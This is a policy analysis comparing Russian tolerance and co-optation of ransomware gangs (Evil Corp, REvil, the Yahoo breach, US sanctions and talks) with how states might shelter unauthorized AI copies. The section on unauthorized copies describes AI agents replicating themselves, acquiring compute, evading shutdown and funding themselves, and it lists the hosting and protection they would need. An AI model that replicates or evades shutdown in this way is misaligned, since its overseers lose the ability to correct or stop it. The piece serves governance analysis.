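# State tolerance of cybercriminals as a model for governments sheltering rogue AI

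## How states shelter hackers, and what a rogue AI copy is

Some governments let computer criminals work from their territory. Russia is the best-documented case. Its security services have recruited some hackers and left many others alone as long as their victims were abroad. North Korea goes further and employs its hackers directly. These arrangements have lately become relevant to AI, because an AI system might one day run on machines its developer cannot reach. The government of the territory where those machines are would then have to decide whether to shut the system down, ignore it or use it. As of December 2026 nobody has confirmed a case of a state sheltering such a system, so the question is hypothetical and any answer relies on comparison. State tolerance of hackers is the closest comparison with a long public record.

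### The ransomware trade

Most of that record concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. An attack usually involves several parties. Makers write and maintain the software. Affiliates are hackers who rent it, break into victims' networks and share the proceeds with the makers. Because makers have to advertise for affiliates, their terms are often public. RansomLook's *eraleign (apt73) — RaaS Rules* preserves a notice in which a gang called Bashe asked newcomers for 0.25 bitcoin from January 2025 and offered them its locking program, a platform for negotiating with victims and, if they wanted, negotiators. Another gang, Anubis, sells help to hackers who have already broken in. According to Sophos, a security company, Anubis gives them a detailed analysis of the victim's data that they can use to pressure the victim.

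Ransomware makers and their affiliates have little trust in each other. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study of Russian cybercrime by the American security company Recorded Future, reports that makers may ask a new affiliate for a $5,000 deposit, forbid ransom demands below $50,000 and delete accounts left idle for a month. In July 2025 an affiliate complained on the criminal forum Ramp that the Qilin gang had withheld its share of the ransoms, a loss of $48,000. Qilin's representative replied, and the forum's administrators closed the dispute without penalizing the gang.

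Ransomware gangs also need suppliers. Bulletproof hosting firms rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests about what runs on them. Launderers turn the ransoms, which victims mostly pay in cryptocurrency, into money the gangs can spend. Analysts now study these suppliers in their own right. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) includes an analysis of "threat activity enablers" that covers both criminals and state hackers.

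Police can seize a server in any country that cooperates, but the gang can rent another. Skilled people are harder to replace, and police can arrest them only where the local government agrees to it. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) quotes Milan Patel, a former technology chief of the FBI's cyber division, who recalled that when American investigators asked Russia for help, the suspects they named would "mysteriously disappear, only to appear later on working for the Russian government". This is one official's recollection of a period of cooperation that had faded by the mid-2010s, but it does explain why a hacker's location can matter more to the police than his identity. A foreign warrant makes travel risky for a hacker who lives in Russia, but it may have little other effect if he stays there.

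### From inability to state-run operations

A state may fail to stop hackers because its police lack the skills or staff. It tolerates hackers when it knows about their illegal activity and chooses not to stop it. It co-opts them when it gets services or information from criminals it could prosecute. In a state-run operation, the state employs and directs the hackers.

One person can pass through several of these arrangements. Dmitry Dokuchaev dealt in stolen payment cards in the early 2000s. Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, reportedly recruited him by threatening to prosecute him, and he rose to the rank of major. In February 2017, American prosecutors indicted him over a theft of Yahoo data that they said served Russian espionage. According to Recorded Future, he kept hacking for money while at the FSB.

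The company sorts such ties into three kinds. A direct link is a precise connection between a state institution and a criminal, as with Dokuchaev. An indirect affiliation is one where nobody can establish such a connection, but there are clear signs that the government uses a criminal's resources or people. The company's example is GameOver Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that criminals built and the Russian government probably used for espionage. Under a tacit agreement, the Kremlin tolerates crimes that have no visible link to the state but whose targets and timing suit Russian interests.

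This last category treats official silence as tolerance, but silence may instead show weakness if officials could not have acted. Recorded Future argues that they could, because Russia has a powerful surveillance apparatus and its services are in regular contact with the criminals. Some of its own evidence is more mixed. In the early 2010s Sergei Mikhailov, then deputy head of the FSB's information security center, told one of the company's sources that the FSB could see into some criminal forums through informants but did not have enough technical experts. So a gang that stayed free in those years may have done so partly because the FSB was unable to stop it.

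Scholars of international relations have drawn the same territory differently. Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Mercenaries*, asks how tightly a state holds the hackers who serve it, and his chapter titles place them on a "tight leash", on a "loose leash" or "on the loose". The review by Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, gives the definitions behind these images:

- Delegation means that the state hands tasks to a group over which it has effective control, as the United States does with its contractors.
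- Orchestration means that it supports a group which shares its ideology, with money or logistics. Iran and Syria are the examples.
- Sanctioning means that it ignores what the group does, and its inaction makes the activity possible. The word has nothing to do with sanctions lists, and "tolerance" is the clearer name for it. The former Soviet Union is the main case.

Jason Healey argues in *Beyond Attribution* (2012) that "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?" to a government deciding how to respond to an attack. He would hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. His spectrum of state responsibility grades a government's part in an attack. Analysts still use it, though they have to decide at what point on it a state counts as a participant. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025)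 defines "state-backed" operations as ranging from those a state encourages to those it integrates with its own. That definition excludes attacks that a state merely ignores, so it would exclude much of what Russia allows.

So the three schemes overlap but don't match exactly. Recorded Future's categories depend partly on what an outsider can prove, Maurer's on control and Healey's on responsibility. Dokuchaev's link to the state was as direct as possible, yet if he was stealing on the side, the state did not control him very tightly.

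Loose control is also risky for the state. In *Projecting Power*, another review of Maurer's book, Mannan (2020) explains that hackers have interests of their own, may take more risks than their patron wanted and can turn against it. States accept these risks partly because many cannot attract enough skilled people into their own units. Using outsiders also makes attacks easier to deny, costs less than open conflict and puts no soldiers in danger. A government may also hope that hackers with ties to it will leave its own agencies alone.

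These relationships also change over time. In Maurer's account, as Weber summarizes it, China moved from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao and then to delegation under Xi Jinping. Russia could mobilize hackers at short notice against Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, after which they were presumably free to return to their usual crimes. Recorded Future argues that Russia has changed in a more lasting way since 2023, with the authorities moving from passively tolerating cybercriminals to managing them as a market. In its account, criminals most likely pay the security services for protection, and the services call on them for data or attacks. A gang that grows too prominent or gives too little can expect police action. The evidence is mostly leaked chats, forum posts and the pattern of Russian arrests, which the company treats as indicators,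 not proof.

### The no-attacks-at-home rule

Under the no-attacks-at-home rule, the best-known condition of Russian tolerance, the authorities leave hackers alone if they spare victims in Russia and in states friendly to it. The rule is an informal understanding, not a law, so the evidence for it comes from what gangs tell their affiliates and whom the police pursue. For years the protected area was Russia and the rest of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics. Medusa, DragonForce and LockBit are among the gangs that explicitly forbid attacks there, according to TechNadu's *RAlord Affiliate Banned for Breaking CIS Ransomware Rule, Infecting Eriell Group*.

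That article describes a breach of the rule in June 2026, when an affiliate of the Nova gang attacked Eriell Group, a company inside the protected area. After the company complained, Nova reportedly banned the affiliate, apologized, offered free help with the recovery and promised not to leak the stolen data. Nova makes its money from extortion, so its willingness to give up a possible ransom suggests that it took the rule seriously.

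Russia's arrests and sentences show its side of the bargain. Unlike most large groups, the Lurk gang stole mainly from victims inside Russia, and its leader, Konstantin Kozlovsky, was jailed there in 2016. His later claim that Dokuchaev ordered him to attack Russian targets for the FSB's benefit is unconfirmed. Russian courts have been more lenient with hackers whose victims were foreign. Suspects in the theft from RBS WorldPay, a payment processor, got suspended sentences, and Recorded Future interprets such outcomes as a signal to other hackers that their punishment will be light if they avoid targets in Russia and the CIS.

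The area under protection seems to have grown. Since May 2024, when the European police agency Europol opened a campaign called Operation Endgame against the gangs' suppliers, Recorded Future has seen ransomware makers bar attacks on the BRICS countries as well. BRICS is a bloc of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and Recorded Future's list of spared countries also includes Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, described a forum post in which the Chaos gang ruled out attacks on BRICS and CIS countries, hospitals and government bodies. The Anubis gang's advertisement, which Sophos examined, also excludes the post-Soviet and BRICS states.

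The gangs' reasons for this are less certain. Recorded Future suggests that a gang could lose its protection at home if it attacked a country Russia regards as a friend. That fits the choice of countries, but it is an inference from the gangs' rules, not from any known order by a Russian official. The gangs may also have private reasons, such as keeping a few places safe to visit. The same study mentions that members of one Russian gang flew to Dubai.

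Nova's apology is better evidence than any gang's written terms, which are a form of advertising. In January 2025, a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 published detailed rules that exempted hospitals (but not plastic surgeons or dentists), schools (but not major universities) and companies with under $4 million in annual revenue. About 90 percent of the victims it listed had already appeared on other gangs' sites, and Recorded Future classes the group as an impostor.

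### Unauthorized AI copies

An unauthorized, or rogue, AI copy is a running instance of an AI model that neither its developer nor any lawful operator has permitted or can switch off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how a population of such copies might arise from AI agents, which are models equipped with software that lets them plan and act over many steps. In what the study calls rogue replication, an agent copies itself, secures computing capacity, evades shutdown and keeps running after its task has ended, all without authorization. The organization that deploys an agent can cap its spending and the number of copies in advance, but the study warns that once copies are loose on the open internet, no party has the standing to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

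A government does have something close to that standing within its own borders, because a copy has to run somewhere. Its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, do nothing until chips in some building process them. A copy would therefore need chips, electricity to run and cool them, and a network connection to reach customers, victims or other copies. It would need earned or stolen money to pay for these, and a payment service willing to handle the funds. It would also need protection from seizure, since police can enter a data center and remove the machines. Ransomware gangs get most of these things from bulletproof hosts and launderers, and a copy could in principle rent from the same firms. But only the host state, where the machines are located, can reliably protect them from seizure.

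How the copy got there would affect what the host state has to decide. An escaped copy has installed itself on a machine outside its developer's control. There may be no culprit in the host state, and the government may not know that the copy exists. A stolen copy is run by the person who took the weights. The thief may well be able to switch it off, but the copy is still unauthorized because he has no legal right to run it. This is the most familiar situation for the host state, because there is a criminal on its territory whom it can arrest, ignore or recruit.

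A person might also release a copy on purpose, setting it up to act on its own behalf with nobody in charge, or an operator might abandon one. Reid and colleagues mention agents that keep running after the person they act for has died, and agents that organizations wrongly believe they have decommissioned. Released and abandoned copies are borderline cases, since the person who started them may have been entitled to use the model. They become unauthorized when nobody entitled to stop them still can, and the permission to use the model has lapsed or never covered running it without control.

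From outside, a government might struggle to tell these situations apart, or even to learn whose copy it had found. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind them. Strictly speaking, a government can tolerate an AI copy only if it knows about it, and it may find out late.

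Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other machines, but a laboratory test cannot show what a government would do with a copy it discovered. The way states have treated hackers is relevant because in both cases the harm may fall mostly on foreigners, foreign police need local help to stop it, and the state can profit while denying any involvement. However, Russian officials have managed hackers by using their fear of prison and desire for money, and it is unclear whether either would help officials control a program that can run in several places at once.

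## Evil Corp: a criminal group that spied for Russia

Evil Corp was a Moscow hacking group that robbed and extorted foreign companies for about a decade. British and American officials say it also spied for the Russian state. If so, Russia co-opted the group as well as tolerating it. The fullest official account is *Evil Corp* (2024), an eight-page paper that Britain's National Crime Agency, which investigates organized crime, published with the FBI and the Australian Federal Police.

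### The family firm

Unlike most cybercrime groups, which exist mainly online, Evil Corp had physical premises in Moscow, including two cafés, and its members went on holiday together. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, brought in his brother, two cousins and his father Viktor, who had previously been involved in money laundering. The agency suggests that the group's talent for laundering mattered even more than its technical skill. The group managed networks of money mules (people who move stolen funds through their own accounts), traded cryptocurrency, set up front companies and employed lawyers. Yakubets made the important decisions and limited what each member knew about the rest of the business. His deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, had worked with him since about 2013.

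By then Yakubets had already helped run the GameOver Zeus network, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* (2024), an analysis by Secureworks researchers. Police and security companies took that network down in May 2014. The next month Yakubets and several former associates launched Dridex, malicious software that collected people's bank login details. They used it against banks in over 40 countries, stole more than $100 million and also rented it to other criminals.

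In mid-2017 the group began using computers infected with Dridex to deploy its own ransomware, BitPaymer, against large or prominent organizations. The National Crime Agency estimates that Evil Corp extorted at least $300 million in total. The group's victims included healthcare providers and government bodies.

### Work for the intelligence services

The agency says that before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. Yakubets handled the contacts. The paper describes him as "developing or seeking to develop" relationships with officials from the FSB, the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU), but it does not say that all three gave him work. A UK government press release from the same day, *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang*, mentions only the FSB and the GRU.

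Five years earlier, in December 2019, the U.S. Treasury Department had said that Yakubets worked for the FSB and was doing projects for the Russian state as of 2017, according to Bloomberg News' *U.S. Sanctions Russian Group ‘Evil Corp’ Over $100 Million Hack* (2019). American prosecutors alleged that he used his access to victims' computers to get confidential documents for the FSB, according to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*. If so, spying took the group little extra effort, because it could take the documents during break-ins it was already making for money.

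Yakubets also had a family connection to the security services. In 2017 he married the daughter of Eduard Benderskiy, a former officer of Vympel, an FSB special forces unit. The Insider's *Organizer of hitmen from FSB's Vympel unit, along with six other Russians* traces Benderskiy's later career in private security, which included an exclusive right to guard Russian oil facilities in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. He does not appear to hold a formal government post now. The National Crime Agency nevertheless calls him a "key enabler" who used his status and contacts to help the group build relationships with intelligence officials. The Treasury dated Yakubets's state projects to the year of the wedding, which is consistent with an introduction through the family but doesn't prove there was one.

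Readers cannot check the agency's central claim. The paper names no operation that Evil Corp carried out for the state, no NATO target and no officer who gave an order. It identifies its evidence only by type, such as police intelligence and reports from private companies. The Secureworks researchers called the paper the clearest picture so far of how Russian cybercrime and intelligence meet, but they judged that it did not "definitively establish" that the state had tasked criminal groups. The family tie has better support. Eckel, Krutov and Dobrynin, in *U.S., British Authorities Publicly Link Ex-FSB Officer To Notorious Russian Ransomware Group*, mention photographs and videos of the wedding that their news organization had found. They add that Benderskiy has not commented publicly on the allegations.

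Evil Corp is also an unusual case. Western officials called its connection with the state exceptional when they named Benderskiy, and the agency contrasts that connection with the more usual relationship of "protection, payoffs and racketeering".

### An earlier case: the Yahoo breach

American prosecutors had already described in much more detail how FSB officers might direct a criminal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, from March 2017, summarizes the indictment of the FSB major Dmitry Dokuchaev, his superior Igor Sushchin and two hackers. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before he could be extradited. That July, Interpol's members, including Russia, received a notice asking for his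 arrest.

According to the indictment, the two officers used Belan instead of detaining him. In late 2014 he stole at least part of a Yahoo database that covered more than 500 million accounts. It contained information needed to forge cookies, the small files websites use to recognize users who have already logged in. With forged cookies the conspirators could open accounts without a password, and they got into at least 6,500. Some belonged to people of interest to an intelligence service, such as Russian journalists and American officials. Others belonged to employees of banks, an airline and other businesses.

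In return, the officers allegedly gave Belan information about FSB investigations and methods that would have helped him avoid capture abroad. He also allegedly used the break-in to make money by searching emails for gift card and credit card numbers, taking the contacts of at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and earning commissions by redirecting Yahoo's search traffic.

When the officers wanted accounts at other email providers, they paid a second hacker, Karim Baratov, to break into them. Baratov lived in Canada, where police arrested him one week after the American request. Russia had received the notice about Belan more than three years earlier. Dokuchaev and Sushchin's unit was also the FBI's official point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime, which made this worse for the Americans. These are allegations in an indictment, not findings of a court, but they are far more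 specific than anything the British agency has published about Evil Corp's work for the state.

### How a designation makes paying risky

On December 5, 2019, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) designated Evil Corp. The notice in the Federal Register (2019) listed the group itself, 17 people, and six companies owned or controlled by one of them, Denis Gusev. The designation froze any property they had within American jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with them. The notice also listed Yakubets separately for helping the FSB. Prosecutors charged him and another senior member, Igor Turashev, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the goal was "to shut down Evil Corp".

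The asset freeze probably meant little to people who lived and banked in Moscow. The ban on dealing with them was more serious, because the group depended on payments from its victims, many of them American. OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) explains how the ban applies to ransoms:

- Liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that paid a designated group even if the company had no reason to know who was behind the attack.
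- The risk extends to anyone who helps with the payment, including insurers, banks and the specialists who respond to attacks.
- A victim can apply for a license to pay, but OFAC starts from the presumption that it will refuse.
- A victim that quickly reports the attack to the authorities and cooperates with them is more likely to get a private warning than a public penalty.

OFAC uses the advisory to tell companies how it intends to use its powers, though the advisory isn't law. It also gives their advisers a strong reason to be careful, because a negotiating firm that handles such payments regularly could face the legal risk with every client, while a victim whose business has stopped may be willing to take it once. *To HADES and Back* (2022), a study by the American security company Mandiant, reports that at least some negotiators refuse to help pay groups known to be under sanctions.

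In July 2020, the smartwatch maker Garmin was attacked with WastedLocker, a new kind of ransomware that several researchers attributed to Evil Corp. According to Sky News' *Garmin 'paid multi-million dollar ransom to criminals using Arete IR', say sources* (2020), the first negotiating firm that Garmin approached would not handle WastedLocker cases because of US sanctions on Evil Corp. Garmin then went to Arete, which considered the link to Evil Corp unproven and reportedly paid the ransom of several million dollars. The US government had not publicly attributed WastedLocker to the group at that point.

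### New names for the same ransomware

A sanctioned group has a reason to rename its ransomware if victims will pay only when they can believe the attacker is not under sanctions. Evil Corp had stopped using BitPaymer by early 2020 and introduced WastedLocker in May, when it also gave up Dridex. In October 2020 OFAC issued the first version of its advisory. WastedLocker then disappeared, and several closely related brands quickly followed, including Hades, Phoenix Locker and PayloadBIN. Mandiant took the timing as a sign that the group was having trouble getting paid under any name researchers had publicly tied to it.

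Evil Corp still collected a very large payment with its Phoenix Locker ransomware. In March 2021 hackers stole data from CNA Financial, one of the largest American insurers, and locked its staff out of the network. They demanded 999 bitcoin, then worth about $55 million, and later raised the demand to 1,099 bitcoin while complaining of wasted time, according to messages in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Supplemental Memo on Committee’s Investigation into Ransomware* (2021). CNA at first ignored the demands and tried to recover its files on its own. It began negotiating within a week and paid $40 million a week later, people familiar with the attack told Bloomberg in a report republished by Carrier Management (2021). The National Crime Agency calls this the largest ransom payment recorded at the time.

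CNA, which sells insurance against cyberattacks, would not discuss the ransom but said it had consulted the FBI and OFAC and followed the law. It had investigated and concluded that the attackers were a group called Phoenix, which was not under sanctions. In 2021, Secureworks was highly confident that Phoenix Locker was a variant of Hades, which other researchers had traced to Evil Corp, but it had not determined which hackers had used Phoenix Locker against CNA. Gangs can share or sell code, so similarities between two programs don't prove who carried out an attack.

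In 2024 the National Crime Agency listed Phoenix Locker among the programs Evil Corp developed and deployed. If that is right, and the group also carried out the attack, it received a record ransom less than sixteen months after it was sanctioned. Official advice during an attack could also be uneven. The House committee found that one of the three companies it studied had to take its sanctions questions to the Treasury, while another got a substantive answer from the FBI.

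Changing brands was difficult because each new program took time to develop and researchers kept recognizing the old code. From 2022, some remaining members instead used LockBit, a ransomware service with many affiliates. Mandiant thought this would help them blend in. A victim would see only LockBit's name, and an investigator would need evidence from earlier in the break-in to tell one affiliate from another. Using LockBit also meant the group didn't have to write its own software. When Mandiant published its findings, LockBit's administrator posted a denial that he was working with Evil Corp, evidently because he thought the association could hurt his business.

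The disguise lasted until police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024. Data from those systems showed that Ryzhenkov was an affiliate who had prepared more than 60 versions of the ransomware and tried to extort at least $100 million. The amount he collected is not public. In May 2024 the United States also sanctioned LockBit's administrator, which made paying any LockBit affiliate about as legally risky as paying Evil Corp.

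### Protection in Moscow

While the group was hiding its name from American victims, it seems to have had much less to fear at home. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) credits this to Benderskiy, who reportedly gave senior members security after the designation and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them. Britain's statement of reasons for sanctioning him, reproduced by the Government of Jersey (2024), refers to "both political and physical protection". The US Treasury also alleged that Yakubets used a job at a Russian company, the National Engineering Corporation, as cover for his criminal work. The Insider names a son of Yury Chaika, Russia's former prosecutor general, as a major investor in the company.

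Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so refusing to extradite the men would not by itself show special favor. Russian courts could have tried them instead, as they had tried the suspects in the RBS WorldPay theft. By October 2024, nearly five years after the designation, Russia had neither handed over the group's leaders nor, according to the British account, pursued them at home. In December 2022, Turashev felt safe enough to enter a programming contest organized by the Wagner mercenary group, in which he and his company came third.

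The designation seems to have damaged Evil Corp, though it did not achieve Mnuchin's aim of shutting the group down. The National Crime Agency reports that the harm attributed to the group fell significantly, that the group found ransoms harder to collect and that many members abandoned their online accounts and restricted their movements. The agency's investigation contributed to the American action, so it is assessing its own operation. It gives no yearly figures for the group's income, so outsiders cannot measure the fall. The British government's press release, issued at the same time, warned that the group and its associates "remain a threat".

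Mandiant's interpretation of the brand changes gives the agency's account some independent support. Secureworks's finding that large Dridex campaigns resumed in early 2020, only weeks after the designation, complicates that account. Some of the decline may also have come from a quarrel between Yakubets and Turashev, which began in mid-2019. Turashev left to run a rival ransomware program, DoppelPaymer. The quarrel predated the American action, though the agency thinks the action made it worse.

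The 2019 measures put pressure on the hackers and on anyone who might pay them, but very little on Benderskiy, who was protecting them. Sanctions could likewise reduce the income of an AI copy that funded itself with ransoms without giving the host state much reason to switch it off. In October 2024 the United States and Britain sanctioned Benderskiy himself, and the United States also sanctioned two of his companies. The Secureworks researchers expected the new sanctions to make business harder for the people named, but not to stop them from working in a country that allowed it.

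## REvil: arrests made at American request

In 2021 the United States went beyond sanctions and asked the Russian government directly to act against ransomware gangs. Seven months after the two presidents discussed the matter in Geneva, the FSB detained 14 suspected members of the REvil gang and said it had acted at American request. This episode is the main test of whether talks can get a host state to stop tolerating hackers, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut it short.

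### The attacks of 2021

In May 2021 ransomware infected the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey. It did not directly affect the systems that control fuel flow, but the company shut the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading, and drivers began panic buying. The FBI blamed a gang called DarkSide. Colonial paid about $5 million in bitcoin, and American authorities recovered $2.3 million the next month, according to *The Biden Administration Cracks Down on Ransomware* (2022), a survey published for the American Society of International Law.

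Weeks later REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor. JBS had to stop work at its American beef plants and paid $11 million. REvil made ransomware and had many affiliates, and IBM researchers estimated it had earned more than $120 million in 2020, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Over the July 4 weekend REvil attacked Kaseya, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers, so a single break-in spread ransomware to companies around the world. The gang demanded $70 million, but Kaseya refused to pay and later got a decryption key from a third party.

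President Joe Biden said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021) that the criminals behind the attack on Colonial were probably living in Russia, but that he did not believe the Russian government was involved. So his complaint was about tolerance, and he wanted an international standard under which governments that knew of such crimes on their territory would act against them. American officials were already in direct contact with Moscow.

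### What Biden asked for in Geneva

Biden met Vladimir Putin on June 16, 2021, between the JBS and Kaseya attacks. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), he gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, from energy to water systems, that should be off limits to any attack, and he wanted Russia to act against ransomware criminals on its territory. The presidents agreed that experts from both countries would work out what was off limits and follow up on specific cases.

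The first request would have been much easier for Russia to meet than the second. Officials could have gone on tolerating the gangs and told them to spare some American targets as well as Russian ones, while the second request meant giving up hackers. That summer a new gang, BlackMatter, promised not to attack American critical infrastructure, which was something like the first request, though there was no visible order from Moscow. In The Record's *White House sees 'sign' in new ransomware group's pledge*, a senior official took this as evidence that the pressure was working. But the promise was easy to make, and some suspected that BlackMatter was DarkSide under a new name.

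Biden appealed mainly to Putin's self-interest. He asked how Putin would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin answered that it would matter. Biden also mentioned America's ability to carry out cyberattacks, although he denied making threats. He told reporters they would find out within six months to a year whether the two countries had "a cybersecurity arrangement that begins to bring some order".

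Putin, for his part, said that Russia had answered all official American inquiries about cyber incidents while the United States had ignored Russia's, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a history by the Moscow think tank PIR Center.

### The expert channel

Russia and the United States had once worked together fairly often. An FBI attaché in Moscow from 2007 to 2009 recalled that they sent each other about 800 requests a year, on everything from financial crime to terrorism, according to Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*. But in the late 1990s, Russian police eagerly traced a series of break-ins at American military and government networks until the trail led to FSB front groups, then apologized and said they could do no more. Helping the Americans could also be dangerous. Sergei Mikhailov, the FSB officer who had told Recorded Future's source about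 the agency's shortage of experts, later got 22 years in prison for treason after allegedly passing information to the FBI.

The new channel was called the White House-Kremlin Experts Group. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, led the American side, and Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian one. PIR Center dates the first informal consultations to the weeks after the Colonial attack. By September 2021, it says, the two governments had revived a 1999 treaty on legal assistance that had been all but frozen for years, and Russia was receiving American files on the gangs REvil, Evil Corp and TrickBot. American officials confirmed that they had shared information about individual hackers but described it only in general terms.

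Putin had proposed broad talks on security in cyberspace, including mutual guarantees against interference in elections. The Americans preferred smaller, less public talks focused on ransomware.

REvil disappeared before the channel had produced any arrests. On July 9, after the Kaseya attack, Biden called Putin and repeated his demand. Four days later the gang's websites went offline, including the pages where victims negotiated and paid. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *REvil is Off-Line*, on Schneier on Security, that the Americans might have taken the gang down, the Russians might have, or the gang might have shut itself down. REvil came back in September. In October U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, hijacked the traffic to the gang's site, and one of REvil's leaders announced that he was leaving because somebody had compromised the server. The gang shut down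 again, about three months before the FSB's raids.

American officials disagreed that autumn about whether anything had changed:

- In September Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, said that attacks had fallen off. In The Record's *U.S. Cyber Czar*, he guessed that the gangs had gone quiet on their own "to see whether the storm will blow over".
- Days later the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, saw "no indication" that Russia had acted. The United States had asked for help with hackers it had already indicted and had received nothing, according to Matishak, in *'No indication' Russia has cracked down on ransomware gangs*.
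- In October an official reported "some steps by the Russian government" in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Virtual Counter-Ransomware Initiative Meeting* (2021), but would not name them. Neuberger told reporters that Russia had committed to act, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.
- In November Inglis told Congress that there had been a "discernible decrease" in attacks from Russia, although it was too soon to know why. Two weeks or so later Bryan Vorndran of the FBI's cyber division testified that the bureau had seen no decrease. He added that it saw only about 20 percent of intrusions at best, according to The Washington Times (2021).

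Abbate and Inglis disagreed less than they seemed to, because Abbate was talking about what Russia had done and Inglis about the number of attacks. Even a clear fall in attacks would have been hard to attribute to the talks, because Cyber Command was attacking REvil at the same time, and in November Europol announced that seven of the gang's affiliates had been caught.

### The raids of January 2022

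On January 14, 2022, the FSB announced that it and the police had searched 25 addresses and detained 14 people. It had seized 426 million rubles (about $5.5 million), more than $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 expensive cars. Krebs on Security quotes the agency's statement that the searches were "based on the appeal of the US authorities", who had told it about REvil's leader. The FSB added that it had informed the Americans of the results.

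The American government welcomed the arrests. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the official credited the experts' channel for them and said one of the detained men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. DarkSide had carried out that attack, but American officials believed the hacker had moved to REvil when DarkSide disappeared. They expected Russia to prosecute the men in its own courts.

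At the time, Russia had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border, and on the day of the announcement hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites. Reuters' *Russia takes down REvil hacking group at U.S. request* (2022) found no indication that the two events were related. The White House official also denied any connection between the arrests and Ukraine, but declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives.

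Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the American security company CrowdStrike, disagreed. He called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy", a signal that Russia would keep cooperating on ransomware as long as the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion.

### How the channel closed

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, less than six weeks after the raids. In April, a U.S. National Security Council spokesperson said the working group had not met since the war began, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports* (2022). The State Department said the channel was "not active" because of the war, in a statement quoted in Adlam's *The US won’t cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore*.

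Russian officials blamed Washington for the end of the talks. In TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*, Khramov said that after the REvil arrests Russia had proposed joint measures to protect both countries' critical infrastructure, and that the White House had then notified Moscow it was leaving the talks. In May, Deputy Foreign Minister Oleg Syromolotov told TASS that the Americans had ended the dialogue in March without explanation.

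The governments therefore agree that the United States stopped the talks but disagree about whether it had good cause. Even PIR Center, which uses the Kremlin's term "Special Military Operation" for the war, describes the suspension as a reaction to the war.

### What the courts decided

The case was narrow from the start. On the day of the raids, the FSB said it had charged the suspects with "illegal circulation of means of payment", according to MSSP Alert's *REvil Ransomware Arrests*. Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022) reported that they faced up to seven years in prison.

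The Russian newspaper Kommersant, as summarized by CyberScoop, reported that by May 2022 prosecutors could accuse the REvil defendants only of buying goods online with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. Russian officials complained that the Americans had not sent enough evidence to prosecute the men for anything else. SC Media's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles* reports that the U.S. Justice Department declined to comment.

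The complaint was convenient but may have been partly true. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy expert in Moscow, told CyberScoop that it might look like an excuse, but he was not surprised that investigators needed information from abroad, because the gang had not attacked Russian organizations. A government that found an unauthorized AI copy on its territory could make the same argument if all the copy's victims were foreign.

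American withdrawal from the channel could explain why prosecutors never added charges for ransomware attacks, but not why the FSB chose a payments charge in January, when the channel was still open.

One defense lawyer, Igor Vagin, suggested that the men go free and help the security services against Ukrainian hackers. Another asked Khramov to get the case dropped, but Security Council staff replied that he would not interfere. The men stayed in custody. Eight of the 14 detainees eventually stood trial, in two groups of four.

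| Defendant | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Daniil Puzyrevsky | October 2024 | 6 years |
| Ruslan Khansvyarov | October 2024 | 5½ years |
| Alexey Malozemov | October 2024 | 5 years |
| Artem Zayets | October 2024 | 4½ years |
| Andrei Bessonov | June 2025 | 5 years, released for time served |
| Mikhail Golovachuk | June 2025 | 5 years, released for time served |
| Roman Muromsky | June 2025 | 5 years, released for time served |
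| Dmitry Korotaev | June 2025 | 5 years, released for time served |

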